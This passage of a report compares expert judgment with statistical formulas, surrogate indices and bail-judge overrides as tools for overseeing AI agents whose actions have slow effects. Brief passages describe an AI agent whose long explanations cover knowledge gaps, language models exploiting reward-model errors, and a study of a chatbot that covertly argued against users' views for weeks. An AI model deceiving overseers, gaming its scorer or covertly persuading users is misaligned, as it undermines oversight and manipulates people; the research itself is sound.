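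A review of 12 observational studies in intensive care found that doctors were better than scoring systems at distinguishing patients who would live from those who would die, using predictions made in the first 24 hours after admission. The review compared the odds of a prediction of death among patients who died with the odds among patients who survived. The ratio of these odds was nearly twice as high for doctors as for scoring systems, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1 times. Both methods were at best moderately accurate. Doctors also help decide whether to continue treatment, so a patient whom the doctor expects to die may be more likely to die for that reason.

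Formulas also have no clear lead in medical diagnosis. A review of simple diagnostic rules found that they were rarely better than doctors' judgment. Where the two differed, it was probably because they used different thresholds for calling a patient ill. Rules that cleared more patients tended to miss more disease.

In both of these areas, the expert can examine the patient in person, and the answer already exists or will be known fairly soon. These two conditions may help the expert, though nobody has tested this across fields. A manager judging the new support policy has neither advantage, because customers haven't reacted to it yet.

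### What made the gap larger or smaller

Grove and Meehl report that clinicians' experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to how they compared with formulas. The judges ranged from complete novices to people with many years in the task. A company therefore cannot assume that a senior manager would close the gap with a formula.

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did less well relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors may give too much weight to a candidate's personality or manner when these have little to do with later performance. An overseer who asks an AI agent to explain its plan might be swayed by a fluent answer in the same way, although none of these studies tested that.

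The type of formula also mattered. According to Grove and Meehl, formulas that gave each input its own weight did better than simple sums of raw scores. More complicated formulas, in which one input changes the effect of another, did better still on average, but almost all of their extra advantage came from one very large study. Without that study, it was about two percentage points. The review of mental health practitioners also found that the gap between practitioners and formulas varied with the kind of prediction, the setting in which the data were collected and the amount of information each had.

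Researchers have also tested whether judges know anything that a formula misses. They fit one formula to the judge's predictions and another to the outcomes, using the same recorded facts. Then they correlate the two formulas' errors to see whether people did better than expected when the judge was more optimistic than usual for someone with those facts. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review in which this correlation was typically zero or very small.

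That seems to conflict with Alur and colleagues' study, in which emergency doctors could tell apart patients with identical scores. A likely explanation is that the doctors saw the patients themselves, while judges in many of the earlier experiments saw only a fixed list of facts.

### Does the gap change with the delay?

The outcomes in these studies took very different amounts of time to appear. Intensive care patients live or die within days or weeks, and Sarbin's students received their grades within a year. The Pennsylvania parole study followed people for a year, while some research on violence has followed patients for several years. Very few outcomes took as long as a decade.

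None of the main reviews appears to have tested whether the gap in accuracy between experts and formulas grows or shrinks as the delay gets longer, which is a serious omission for anyone applying them to long-horizon actions. Research on predicting violence gives only a partial answer. An influential summary of the early studies concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one out of three predictions of violence over several years. Being right one time in three is much better than chance if only one patient in ten becomes violent, but many people took the result to mean that clinicians could not predict violence at all. An article on MDedge, a medical news site, reports that later research with better methods found clinicians clearly better than chance over days, months and years. These findings show that clinical judgment can retain some value over long periods,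 but they don't compare it with a formula at each delay.

The hiring review's figures are too weak to settle whether the formulas' lead over experts narrows with time. The formulas led by 0.15 for training, which is usually over in weeks or months, and by only 0.06 for advancement, which can take years. But the training figures come from 188 people, and one of the five samples under "advancement" lists training performance as its outcome. Managers who saw the experts' ratings may also have used them to decide whom to promote.

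Grove and Meehl note that someone who predicts from a causal story has to guess at everything that might happen along the way, such as whom a parolee will meet. A formula fitted to past cases doesn't need those guesses, because the past outcomes already include the effects of such events. This should help the formula over long delays, provided that such events stay about as common as before. But a longer delay also means that the cases it was fitted to are older and the world has had more time to change.

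Grove and Meehl knew of no general finding on how many years pass before a formula's weights become seriously wrong. They recommended rechecking a formula after several years and updating it after a major change.

A company could fairly easily test whether the gap in accuracy between a manager and a formula changes as they predict further ahead. Both would predict which of several hundred subscribers will have left after one month, six months and two years. Because the subscribers would be the same at every date, a change in the gap could not be due to different kinds of cases. The main drawback is the two-year wait, which the company could avoid by using old files if it could hide the outcomes properly.

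### Objections to the comparisons

#### The experts were not good enough

Feedback does not seem to lift clinicians above the formulas, although critics have argued that the clinicians in these studies were naive and would have won if someone had shown them their mistakes. In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave judges feedback as they diagnosed patients from a personality test. They learned the right answer immediately after each of 861 trials but still did not come close to a formula that added up four scores with equal weights. Other studies of feedback had mixed results. Grove and Meehl conclude that when feedback helps, it brings weaker clinicians closer to the better ones but does not lift the better ones above the formula. They also point out that an analyst could use the same feedback to improve the formula.

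A particular expert may still be exceptional. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which only one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. Any clinician who claims to be one of those few needs a record of scored predictions. That requirement seems reasonable for clinicians who see hundreds of patients, but an overseer of actions whose consequences appear slowly might be exceptional and have no way to collect such a record.

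#### Researchers picked outcomes that suit formulas

Grove and Meehl reply that the studies cover a very wide range of subjects, and that critics should name a field where they think informal judgment is better and test that claim. They add that many of the researchers, including Meehl, had hoped the results would favour clinicians, which makes deliberate bias unlikely.

The reply is less convincing about the form of the questions. Cancer recovery and football games are very different subjects, but both meet Recht's requirements and have plenty of earlier cases. Adding more subjects like these does not show how experts and formulas compare on open-ended questions.

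#### The formulas had already seen the answers

A formula tested on the same people it was fitted to will look more accurate than it is. In one study from the hiring review, a formula fitted to 35 employees using six kinds of information had a correlation of 0.78 with their job performance. Random numbers in place of those six kinds of information would typically have produced a correlation of about 0.4.

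To address this objection, Kuncel and colleagues excluded formulas whose inputs the original researchers had chosen after seeing which ones worked. For the remaining formulas, they estimated how much of the correlation would remain in new cases. The objection has some force, because under the strictest version of this correction the formulas lost their advantage for two of the five outcomes. The experts did not move ahead for any of the five.

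Fitted weights do not explain the whole gap, because some formulas had none. In five of the nine job-performance samples, the formula combined the candidates' scores with equal weights. The averages for those five samples, weighted by sample size, are about 0.32 for the formulas and 0.22 for the experts, a lead about as large as in the full set of nine. Burgess's tally and Wittman's scale also did not take their weights from the cases they predicted.

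#### Circumstances change, and people can adapt

Kuncel and colleagues consider the argument that experts can adjust when a job changes, while a formula stays the same. They found no evidence that this happens. The main parts of a manager's job, for instance, look much the same in recent research as they did decades ago. They also note that a formula with somewhat wrong weights still works reasonably well unless a factor that was a good sign becomes a bad one, which they say nobody has ever observed in hiring.

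AI agents could be different. Suppose that one agent's long explanations usually went with careful work, and the company then switches to a new model that writes its longest explanations when it is covering up a gap in its knowledge. A formula that counted length as a good sign would now give higher scores to the explanations that hide gaps. An overseer might notice the change, or might also have learned to trust long explanations. Kuncel and colleagues' remedy of putting the expert's new weights into the formula would work only once someone had noticed.

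### Actions without precedent

In almost all of these studies, the people varied but the situation was familiar. Wittman's patients were all going to have electroshock therapy, and the task was to predict which of them would improve. The support manager, by contrast, has to predict the effect of a new policy on subscribers the company already knows well. A formula fitted to old records might be very good at identifying the customers most likely to leave, but have no data on how many more would leave if the company closed every ticket within an hour.

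These studies also lack outcomes for some cases. Parole studies can follow only the people a board released, and hiring studies can measure job performance only for the people a firm hired. Kuncel and colleagues say that such selection usually lowers the correlations, but they did not have enough data to correct for it. Overseers of AI agents may block the most unusual actions, so past results would mostly describe routine ones.

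The formula's advantage over long delays also depends on precedents. Past parole outcomes already reflect the effects of new friends, lost jobs and other common events in parolees' lives, but there are no past outcomes for a policy that nobody has tried. Someone could still write a formula to predict the policy's effects, but its accuracy would be unknown. The formulas that outperformed experts in these reviews were ones that researchers could check against results.

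## Building a formula before the outcomes are known

The support company can't fit a formula to the results of a policy that nobody has tried. It could instead fit one to the manager's judgments of many proposals, or use customers' behavior in the first month to predict their behavior over the year. An error in either method may go unnoticed until the final result is known.

### A formula that copies the judge

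*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist only occasionally finds out what a caller did, so there are too few outcomes for fitting a formula, but there are plenty of judgments. An analyst can record facts about each call, such as the number of past attempts and whether the caller has a weapon, and find the weights on those facts that best reproduce the psychologist's ratings. The analyst can then use the weighted sum to rate new callers.

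The idea is older than Burgess's parole table. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that Henry Wallace, later Vice President of the United States, suggested in 1923 using such formulas to find out what a corn judge considered. Psychologists call the method "bootstrapping", which has a different meaning in statistics.

The support manager could rate 100 proposals by how likely each one is to drive customers away. Most of the proposals could be invented, because the method needs only the manager's ratings. The analyst would describe each proposal by a few facts, such as how quickly tickets close and whether an engineer sees the complaint. The analyst would then fit a weight for each fact to the manager's ratings.

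The copy can be more accurate than the manager because, like any formula, it is consistent. The *lens model equation*, which psychologists worked out in the 1960s, shows how much this matters:

r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The table explains the terms and gives their average values in Goldberg's study and in *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a review of 259 prediction tasks.

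| Term | What it measures | Goldberg | Karelaia and Hogarth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | Accuracy: the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| R_e | Predictability: how closely the best weighted sum of the facts follows the outcomes | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| R_s | Consistency: how closely a weighted sum of the facts follows the judge's predictions | 0.77 | 0.80 |
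| G | Matching: the correlation between those two weighted sums | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| C | Extra knowledge: the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A copy of the judge is perfectly consistent, so R_s becomes 1 and the second half of the equation becomes zero. The copy's accuracy is therefore G × R_e, which is 0.31 in Goldberg's study and 0.64 in the review. Copying a judge gains consistency but loses whatever the judge knew that a weighted sum can't express, which might be an unrecorded fact or a way of reading two facts together.

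Goldberg's figures come from a 1970 experiment, which Kahneman and Klein cite as evidence of inconsistency. In it, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients, using 11 scores from a personality test for each of 861 patients. The copy was more accurate than the psychologist for 25 of the 29. Goldberg also built copies from the psychologists' judgments of some of the patients and tested them on the rest. Copies based on half the patients beat the psychologists in 86 percent of comparisons, and copies based on only a tenth did so in 72 percent.

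The gain was small, however, and averaging people's judgments worked better. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the true diagnoses, and modelling that average did not improve it because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A company with several qualified overseers might therefore do better to average their ratings than to copy one of them, if it can spare their time. The most accurate of the 29 copies reached 0.43, but Goldberg found no reliable way to tell which psychologist to copy without knowing the diagnoses.

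### What the copy gets wrong

Suppose that five facts about a proposal, given the best weights, would predict customer losses with a correlation of 0.6. The manager's weights are decent (G = 0.8), and the manager is fairly consistent (R_s = 0.75) but has no extra knowledge. The manager's accuracy is then 0.36, and the copy's is 0.48. If the manager also learns useful things from phone calls to customers, so that C is 0.3, the manager's accuracy rises to about 0.52, above the copy's.

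Now suppose the manager believes that closing tickets quickly keeps customers, when in fact it loses them. If that mistake is serious enough to lower G to −0.2, the manager's predictions have a correlation of −0.09 with the outcomes, and the copy's have −0.12 because it makes the same mistake more consistently.

Averaging several managers' judgments doesn't solve this problem if they all share the belief. Goldberg quotes a 1965 book in which Cronbach and Gleser give the same warning about misconceptions that judges share.

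In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, scored several features of each and rated the overall severity of the disease. Dawes reports that the overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived. The features did predict survival once a researcher fitted weights to the survival times, so the doctors had recorded useful information but combined it badly. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) include this study in their review, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, and find that linear models fitted to the doctors' ratings did no better than the doctors. Finding the right weights required the survival times, and for a long-horizon action the equivalent data do not exist yet.

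It is also unclear how much a copy improves on an expert. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, copies beat novices by 0.11 on average but experts by only 0.01. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that the experts were using information the copies lacked. These gains may be slightly too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the copies' accuracy from the same cases the original researchers had used to build the copies. The published version of the review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little.

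Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies that gave the judges feedback, so their review is closer to the situation of someone judging slow effects. Copies were more accurate than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a slightly smaller set of tasks for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose to 0.23, and experts benefited more than novices. Because the two analyses disagree about experts, a company shouldn't assume that copying an experienced overseer will help much.

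### Equal weights

The weights may not need to come from a judge. Dawes compared copies of judges with formulas that used random weights and formulas that gave every fact the same weight. To make the random formulas, he and his colleague Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of weights for each group of cases. They decided beforehand only whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. They also put all the facts on a common scale, so that a test score in the hundreds would not outweigh a grade average between 0 and 4 just because its numbers were larger.

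The table gives the correlations with the outcomes for four of the comparisons. The last column is for weights that researchers fitted to known outcomes and then tested on other cases.

| Prediction | Judge | Copy of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
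| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the judge and the copy in every row. They also did better than fitted weights for the student predictions, which involved about 100 students each. The fitted weights had a clear lead only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases. Dawes puts the number of cases needed before fitted weights become worthwhile at 15 or 20 for each fact. (The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee is shaky, because only 23 of the 111 students had comparable ratings.)

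Equal weights work this well because moderate changes in the weights have little effect on the ranking. If two facts are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.8. Choosing the right facts and knowing whether each should raise or lower the score matter much more, and Dawes thinks people are good at both.

That makes equal weights attractive for a company with four past policy changes, but the direction of an effect is often the hardest part of judging a new policy. The manager may not know whether an automatic credit will please customers or annoy them. If the manager guesses wrong, the credit will push the prediction in the wrong direction, and equal weighting won't correct the error.

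People can also use equal weights to choose between policies, as Denver did in the 1970s. Its police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. The decision-makers told two researchers that they cared about stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each point. Because the decision-makers couldn't agree on how much each point mattered, the researchers gave all three equal weight. They found a bullet that the experts rated as more effective and less likely to injure people than the existing one, and the city adopted it. This settled the dispute, but the agreement isn't evidence that the experts predicted injuries correctly.

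Dawes also discusses a graduate school that wants to predict how fulfilled its students will be in their careers, which nobody could measure until at least 20 years after they finish. He suggests adding up test scores, college grades and letters of recommendation, since doing better on each probably goes with a more fulfilling career. Critics had objected that formulas might lose their advantage over people when predicting so far ahead. Dawes replies that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody has given a reason why formulas should get worse faster than people. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show how accurate the 20-year formula would be.

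One of the studies he describes did involve a delay of years. Forty-three bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74 percent of the firms on average, and copies of them were right about 72 percent. Goldberg later rescaled some very uneven ratios and found that 72 percent of the copies then beat their loan officers. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave the right answer for 80 percent of the firms. All of these methods depended on warning signs that had preceded earlier bankruptcies, and a new support policy may have no signs as well understood as a firm's debts.

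### Copying the people who rate AI outputs

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on people's ratings of AI outputs. The reward model then scores new outputs in the raters' place, and the developers train the language model to get high scores. This resembles Goldberg's method because both fit a model to human judgments rather than to later outcomes, but it is only an analogy, since the studies of judges described here weren't about AI. If raters like a support policy because they can't see that customers will leave next year, a reward model trained on their ratings will probably give such policies high scores too, unless someone shows the raters real or simulated outcomes first.

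A reward model differs from Goldberg's weighted sum in two important ways. It is usually a large neural network, so it can copy ways of combining facts that a weighted sum would miss. It is also used to train the language model it scores, whereas nobody trained Goldberg's patients to get a particular score. A language model trained to get high scores may learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, so a small error in the ratings could matter a great deal.

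### Predicting the late outcome from early measurements

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Technology companies use surrogates routinely because most of their experiments are short. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how people in the industry do this, describes the simplest kind, an "autosurrogate". A company takes the early effect on the same measure it cares about in the long run and may multiply it by a conversion factor. The support company could count cancellations in the first month and scale them up to a year. But that count would include few of the customers who leave only after meeting the same fault a third time.

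A *surrogate index*, a method developed by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, combines several early measurements. First, an analyst takes old records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, and fits a formula that predicts one from the other. Then the company tries the new action on some customers, takes the same early measurements and puts them into the formula. If S stands for the early measurements, X for what the company knew about each customer beforehand and Y for the late outcome, the formula estimates

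μ(S, X) = the average of Y among past customers with the same S and X

The estimated long-term effect is the average of μ under the new policy minus its average under the old one. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions that this requires:

- The two groups of customers must be comparable to start with, apart from differences that X records. Assigning customers to the policies at random takes care of this.
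- Once the analyst knows S and X, knowing which policy a customer had must give no further information about Y. This is the *surrogacy* assumption.
- Customers with the same S and X must have the same average outcome in the old records and in the new experiment. This is the *comparability* assumption.

Suppose the support company puts 2,000 randomly chosen customers on the new policy and keeps another 2,000 on the old one. In its old records, 30 percent of customers who reported the same fault twice in a month left within a year, compared with 8 percent of the others. After a month of the trial, 10 percent of the customers on the old policy have reported a fault twice, and 15 percent of those on the new policy have. The predicted losses over the year are 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 8 = 10.2 percent under the old policy and 0.15 × 30 + 0.85 × 8 = 11.3 percent under the new one. The manager can see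 a likely rise of 1.1 percentage points in customer losses eleven months before the year ends.

An analyst who used satisfaction scores would reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose 7 percent of satisfied customers and 15 percent of dissatisfied ones left in the past, and the new policy raises the share of satisfied customers from 60 to 80 percent.

| Early measurement | Old policy | New policy | Predicted yearly losses, old policy | Predicted yearly losses, new policy |
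| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported the same fault twice | 10% | 15% | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| Satisfied with support | 60% | 80% | 10.2% | 8.6% |

Both calculations are correct, so at least one of them must rest on a false assumption. In the old records, many satisfied customers were probably satisfied because an engineer had fixed their fault. Under the new policy, they are satisfied because they got a credit, and the fault is still there. The policy affects losses through unrepaired faults, which the satisfaction score doesn't capture, so surrogacy fails. Counting repeated reports is a better choice, but if customers learn that reporting a fault only gets them another apology, some will stop reporting it, and the count will understate the problem.

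Combining more measurements helps only if they capture the ways the policy affects losses. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that even this may not be enough, because something unrecorded may influence both the early measurement and the late outcome. Customers who badly need the software might be patient with support and unlikely to leave. Satisfaction and loyalty would then be correlated in the records even if raising satisfaction did nothing for loyalty. In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, an experiment raises people's early activity on a service but more of them eventually leave.

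When the assumptions hold, the index can be more precise than the late outcome, because people leave for many reasons unrelated to support and the index excludes that variation. With 2,000 customers in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of nearly two percentage points in actual yearly losses, enough to hide a real rise of 1.1 points. The prediction from repeated faults would have a margin of error of about half a point, if the 30 and 8 percent rates are accurate.

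### When early measurements have worked and failed

The most relevant test of the surrogate index also involved subscribers. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers working with *The Boston Globe* studied which digital subscribers should get a discount to stop them leaving. They used early data to predict the effect on revenue over 18 months, then waited 18 months to check. From the second month onwards, the predicted effects were statistically indistinguishable from the actual effect.

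The researchers also compared ways of choosing who gets a discount. Choosing subscribers to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the newspaper's existing practice. So the early data helped predict later revenue, but early revenue was a poor target to maximize. This is encouraging for the support company, since the business and the outcome are similar. But it is little evidence about actions with no close precedent, because a discount is a familiar kind of offer.

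*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the method on 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, running more and shorter experiments was worth some loss of reliability. That makes sense for a company that runs hundreds of experiments and can reverse most changes, but it is a weaker argument for accepting one large change that would be hard to undo.

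In medicine, one early measurement failed badly. Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It accepted only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Its 1991 results covered two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

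The link between extra beats and death was real, so doctors would not have foreseen the danger from better records of it. The drugs reduced the extra beats but could also set off fatal heart rhythms, an effect that the count didn't measure. An AI agent's new policy could fail for the same reason. The more unusual the action, the less sure anyone can be that existing early measurements capture all its effects.

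A manager who relies on a surrogate index can limit this risk by keeping a randomly chosen group of customers on the old policy for the full year. The company could then compare actual losses in the two groups with the prediction. That check would come too late to prevent harm to customers on the new policy, but the company might avoid using the same misleading measurement for its next decision.

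### Measuring the slow effect directly

If the delay is short enough, researchers can wait for the outcome. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did this for a chatbot that secretly tried to change people's opinions. They recruited 3,160 people, who used the chatbot for four weeks to get familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, the chatbot openly tried to persuade some of the ordinary version's users in a single conversation.

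The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much, so anyone who had assumed the longer effort would have the larger effect would have been badly wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that persuasion fades with time, because the two treatments differed in more than length. One chatbot persuaded people covertly and could raise the subject only when it fitted the conversation, while the other did so openly and spent a whole conversation on it. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation in the same survey, so that effect may not have lasted. To find out what time alone does, they would have had to give people the same kind of persuasion for different lengths of time, or survey the same people again months later.

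## What happens when people may overrule a formula

In most workplaces that use a formula, a person sees its prediction and can still decide against it. The older comparisons can't show how well this works, because the experts in them predicted without seeing the formula's answer. A person with the final say can reject a prediction that is right or accept one that is wrong. Records from courts and companies show the overall effect of overrides. In experiments, researchers can count each kind of mistake separately because they know the right answers.

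### Missing outcomes

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case is over. A defendant who goes home may miss a court date or commit another crime, but one who stays in jail can do neither, so nobody finds out whether the judge was right to worry. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on evaluating algorithms, gave this difficulty its name. The "labels" are the outcomes, which exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. The company has the same gap in its records when the support manager vetoes a policy.

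An analyst can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants who were released. Two defendants may have the same score, but the judge may have jailed one of them because the file mentioned a threat against a witness. An analyst who assumed that the two were equally dangerous would overrate a formula that released both.

Random assignment of cases to judges offers a way round this. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge, who releases 900, and another 1,000 to a strict judge, who releases 700. An analyst removes from the lenient judge's 900 the 200 whom a formula rates as riskiest. The remaining 700 were all released, so the court knows how many of them got into trouble. If 70 did, compared with 100 of the 700 whom the strict judge released, then using the formula to pick the extra 200 to detain would have led to less trouble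 than the strict judge's decisions, with just as many people released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared bail judges with a machine-learning formula, using random assignment among other methods. In a simulation, the formula reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent with no more people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. The judges worked without the formula, so the comparison doesn't show what they would do with its advice.

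### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who saw a formula's advice. The formula adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age and earlier arrests. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommends jail for anyone who scores 6 for the risk of a new arrest. The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The report gave the scores and information the formula ignores, such as the defendant's address and an official's notes on threats or signs of mental illness.

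The 62 judges handled 37,855 cases between late 2016 and early 2020. They rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

Some judges may override a formula only because they want to release more people, or fewer, than its designers did. To separate that preference from skill at predicting, the researchers compared each judge with the formula at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, they estimated how many people would have got into trouble if the formula had picked the safest 85 percent. This required estimating how often people whom judges had jailed would have got into trouble if released. For each cut-off score, they plotted every judge's release rate among defendants up to that score against the share of those released who got into trouble. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100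 percent. The extension was usually short, since many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

In the table, misconduct means missing a court date or a new arrest. The last two rows are estimates.

| Who chose | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judges | 83% | 15.9% |
| The formula | Just over 80% | 13.8% |
| Nobody (everyone goes home) | 100% | 14.7% |

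The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct on average than the formula's would have at the same release rates. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the formula. The formula was not a very strong benchmark, since it did only about a percentage point better than releasing everyone.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, but that figure is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent. The uncertainty comes from the table's estimate that misconduct would have been 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. That estimate implies a rate of only about 9 percent among the people jailed, lower than among those the judges released. But the 14.7 percent has a margin of about two points either way, and the people jailed were only 17 percent of the total,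 so their rate could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percent.

Without random assignment, the data would have shown almost nothing about how many judges did worse than the formula. The estimated share ranged from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether the researchers assumed that none or all of the people in jail would have got into trouble if released.

About 10 percent of the judges did better than the formula. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise), so luck alone does not explain the differences between them. The better judges overrode the formula about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores, so limiting the number of overrides would not have separated good judges from bad ones. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict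 who did well. The only background that did was police work, and former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

The better judges seem to have made better use of facts outside the formula. The weaker ones gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings in the official's notes. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The researchers treat this part of their evidence as suggestive, and the division into better and weaker judges was rough.

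### Hiring managers and doctors

Overrides also went badly at 15 firms that hire for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied these firms as they began giving applicants an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 percent longer than earlier hires. This matters to the firms because their median worker leaves after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

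Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool was not hired, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22 percent of the possible exceptions. Among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants, those one standard deviation above the average in exceptions hired people who stayed in the job for about 6 percent less time.

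These firms also couldn't know how long rejected applicants would have stayed. But they hired some passed-over applicants a month or more later. Greens hired this way stayed 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, greens stayed about 14 percent longer and yellows about 12 percent longer. The managers may have been looking for fast workers rather than ones who would stay, but the six firms with data on output per hour showed no sign that exceptions increased it.

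The records do not show who was offered a job, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined would appear to have overridden the test. The result still held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such hires are less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' own impressions may be more useful in complex jobs. The managers they studied seldom supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to correct mistaken beliefs. Overseers of slow-acting policies have much the same problem.

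In medicine, a record of overrides may cover only one direction, such as decisions to scan a patient but not decisions against scanning. *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems* examined 1,566 CT scans done at a teaching hospital to look for blood clots in the lungs. Several scoring rules help doctors decide who needs such a scan. When doctors followed a rule called YEARS, 18 percent of the scans showed a clot, compared with 6 percent when they skipped any of its steps. For the Wells score, the figures were 19 and 11 percent. Of the scans that doctors ordered on a hunch, with no mention of any rule, 15 percent showed a clot, not far below the overall rate of 17 percent.

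A missed clot can kill, so scanning people with a 6 percent chance of a clot may still be reasonable. The study also has no results for patients who weren't scanned, so it can't measure how many clots were missed, either by following a rule or by ignoring it.

Angelova and colleagues cite two other medical studies that suggest different conclusions about departing from guidelines. In a 2021 study of treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, most departures were not justified by measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. A 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

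### Doctors with advice from a language model

One experiment shows both kinds of mistake in the same group of people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

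The important cases are the 219 in which either the physician's first answer or the model's was right, but not both.

| | Only the model was right at first | Only the physician was right at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | 171 | 48 |
| Physician's final answer was right | 110 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer was wrong | 61 | 17 |

The physicians rejected correct advice in 61 cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 17. They made the two mistakes at almost the same rate, a little over a third, and rejecting good advice caused more errors only because the model was right more often. These counts imply that the model was right 87.5 percent of the time, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answers. They rejected the model's advice in 92 of these cases and were right in 31, about one in three, but they needed to be right in half to break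 even.

Both mistakes were related to how physicians judged the cited sources. When they thought at least one source supported a correct answer, they adopted it 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when they saw no support. But when the model was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians kept only 8 of 23 correct answers, compared with 23 of 25 when no source did. These counts are small, and the ratings were not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more favorably, although they had been told to rate the two separately.

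Other trials with language models fit the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in a 2025 trial managed patients better with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or a second opinion. Physicians with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone in either trial.

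### When the pair does better than either alone

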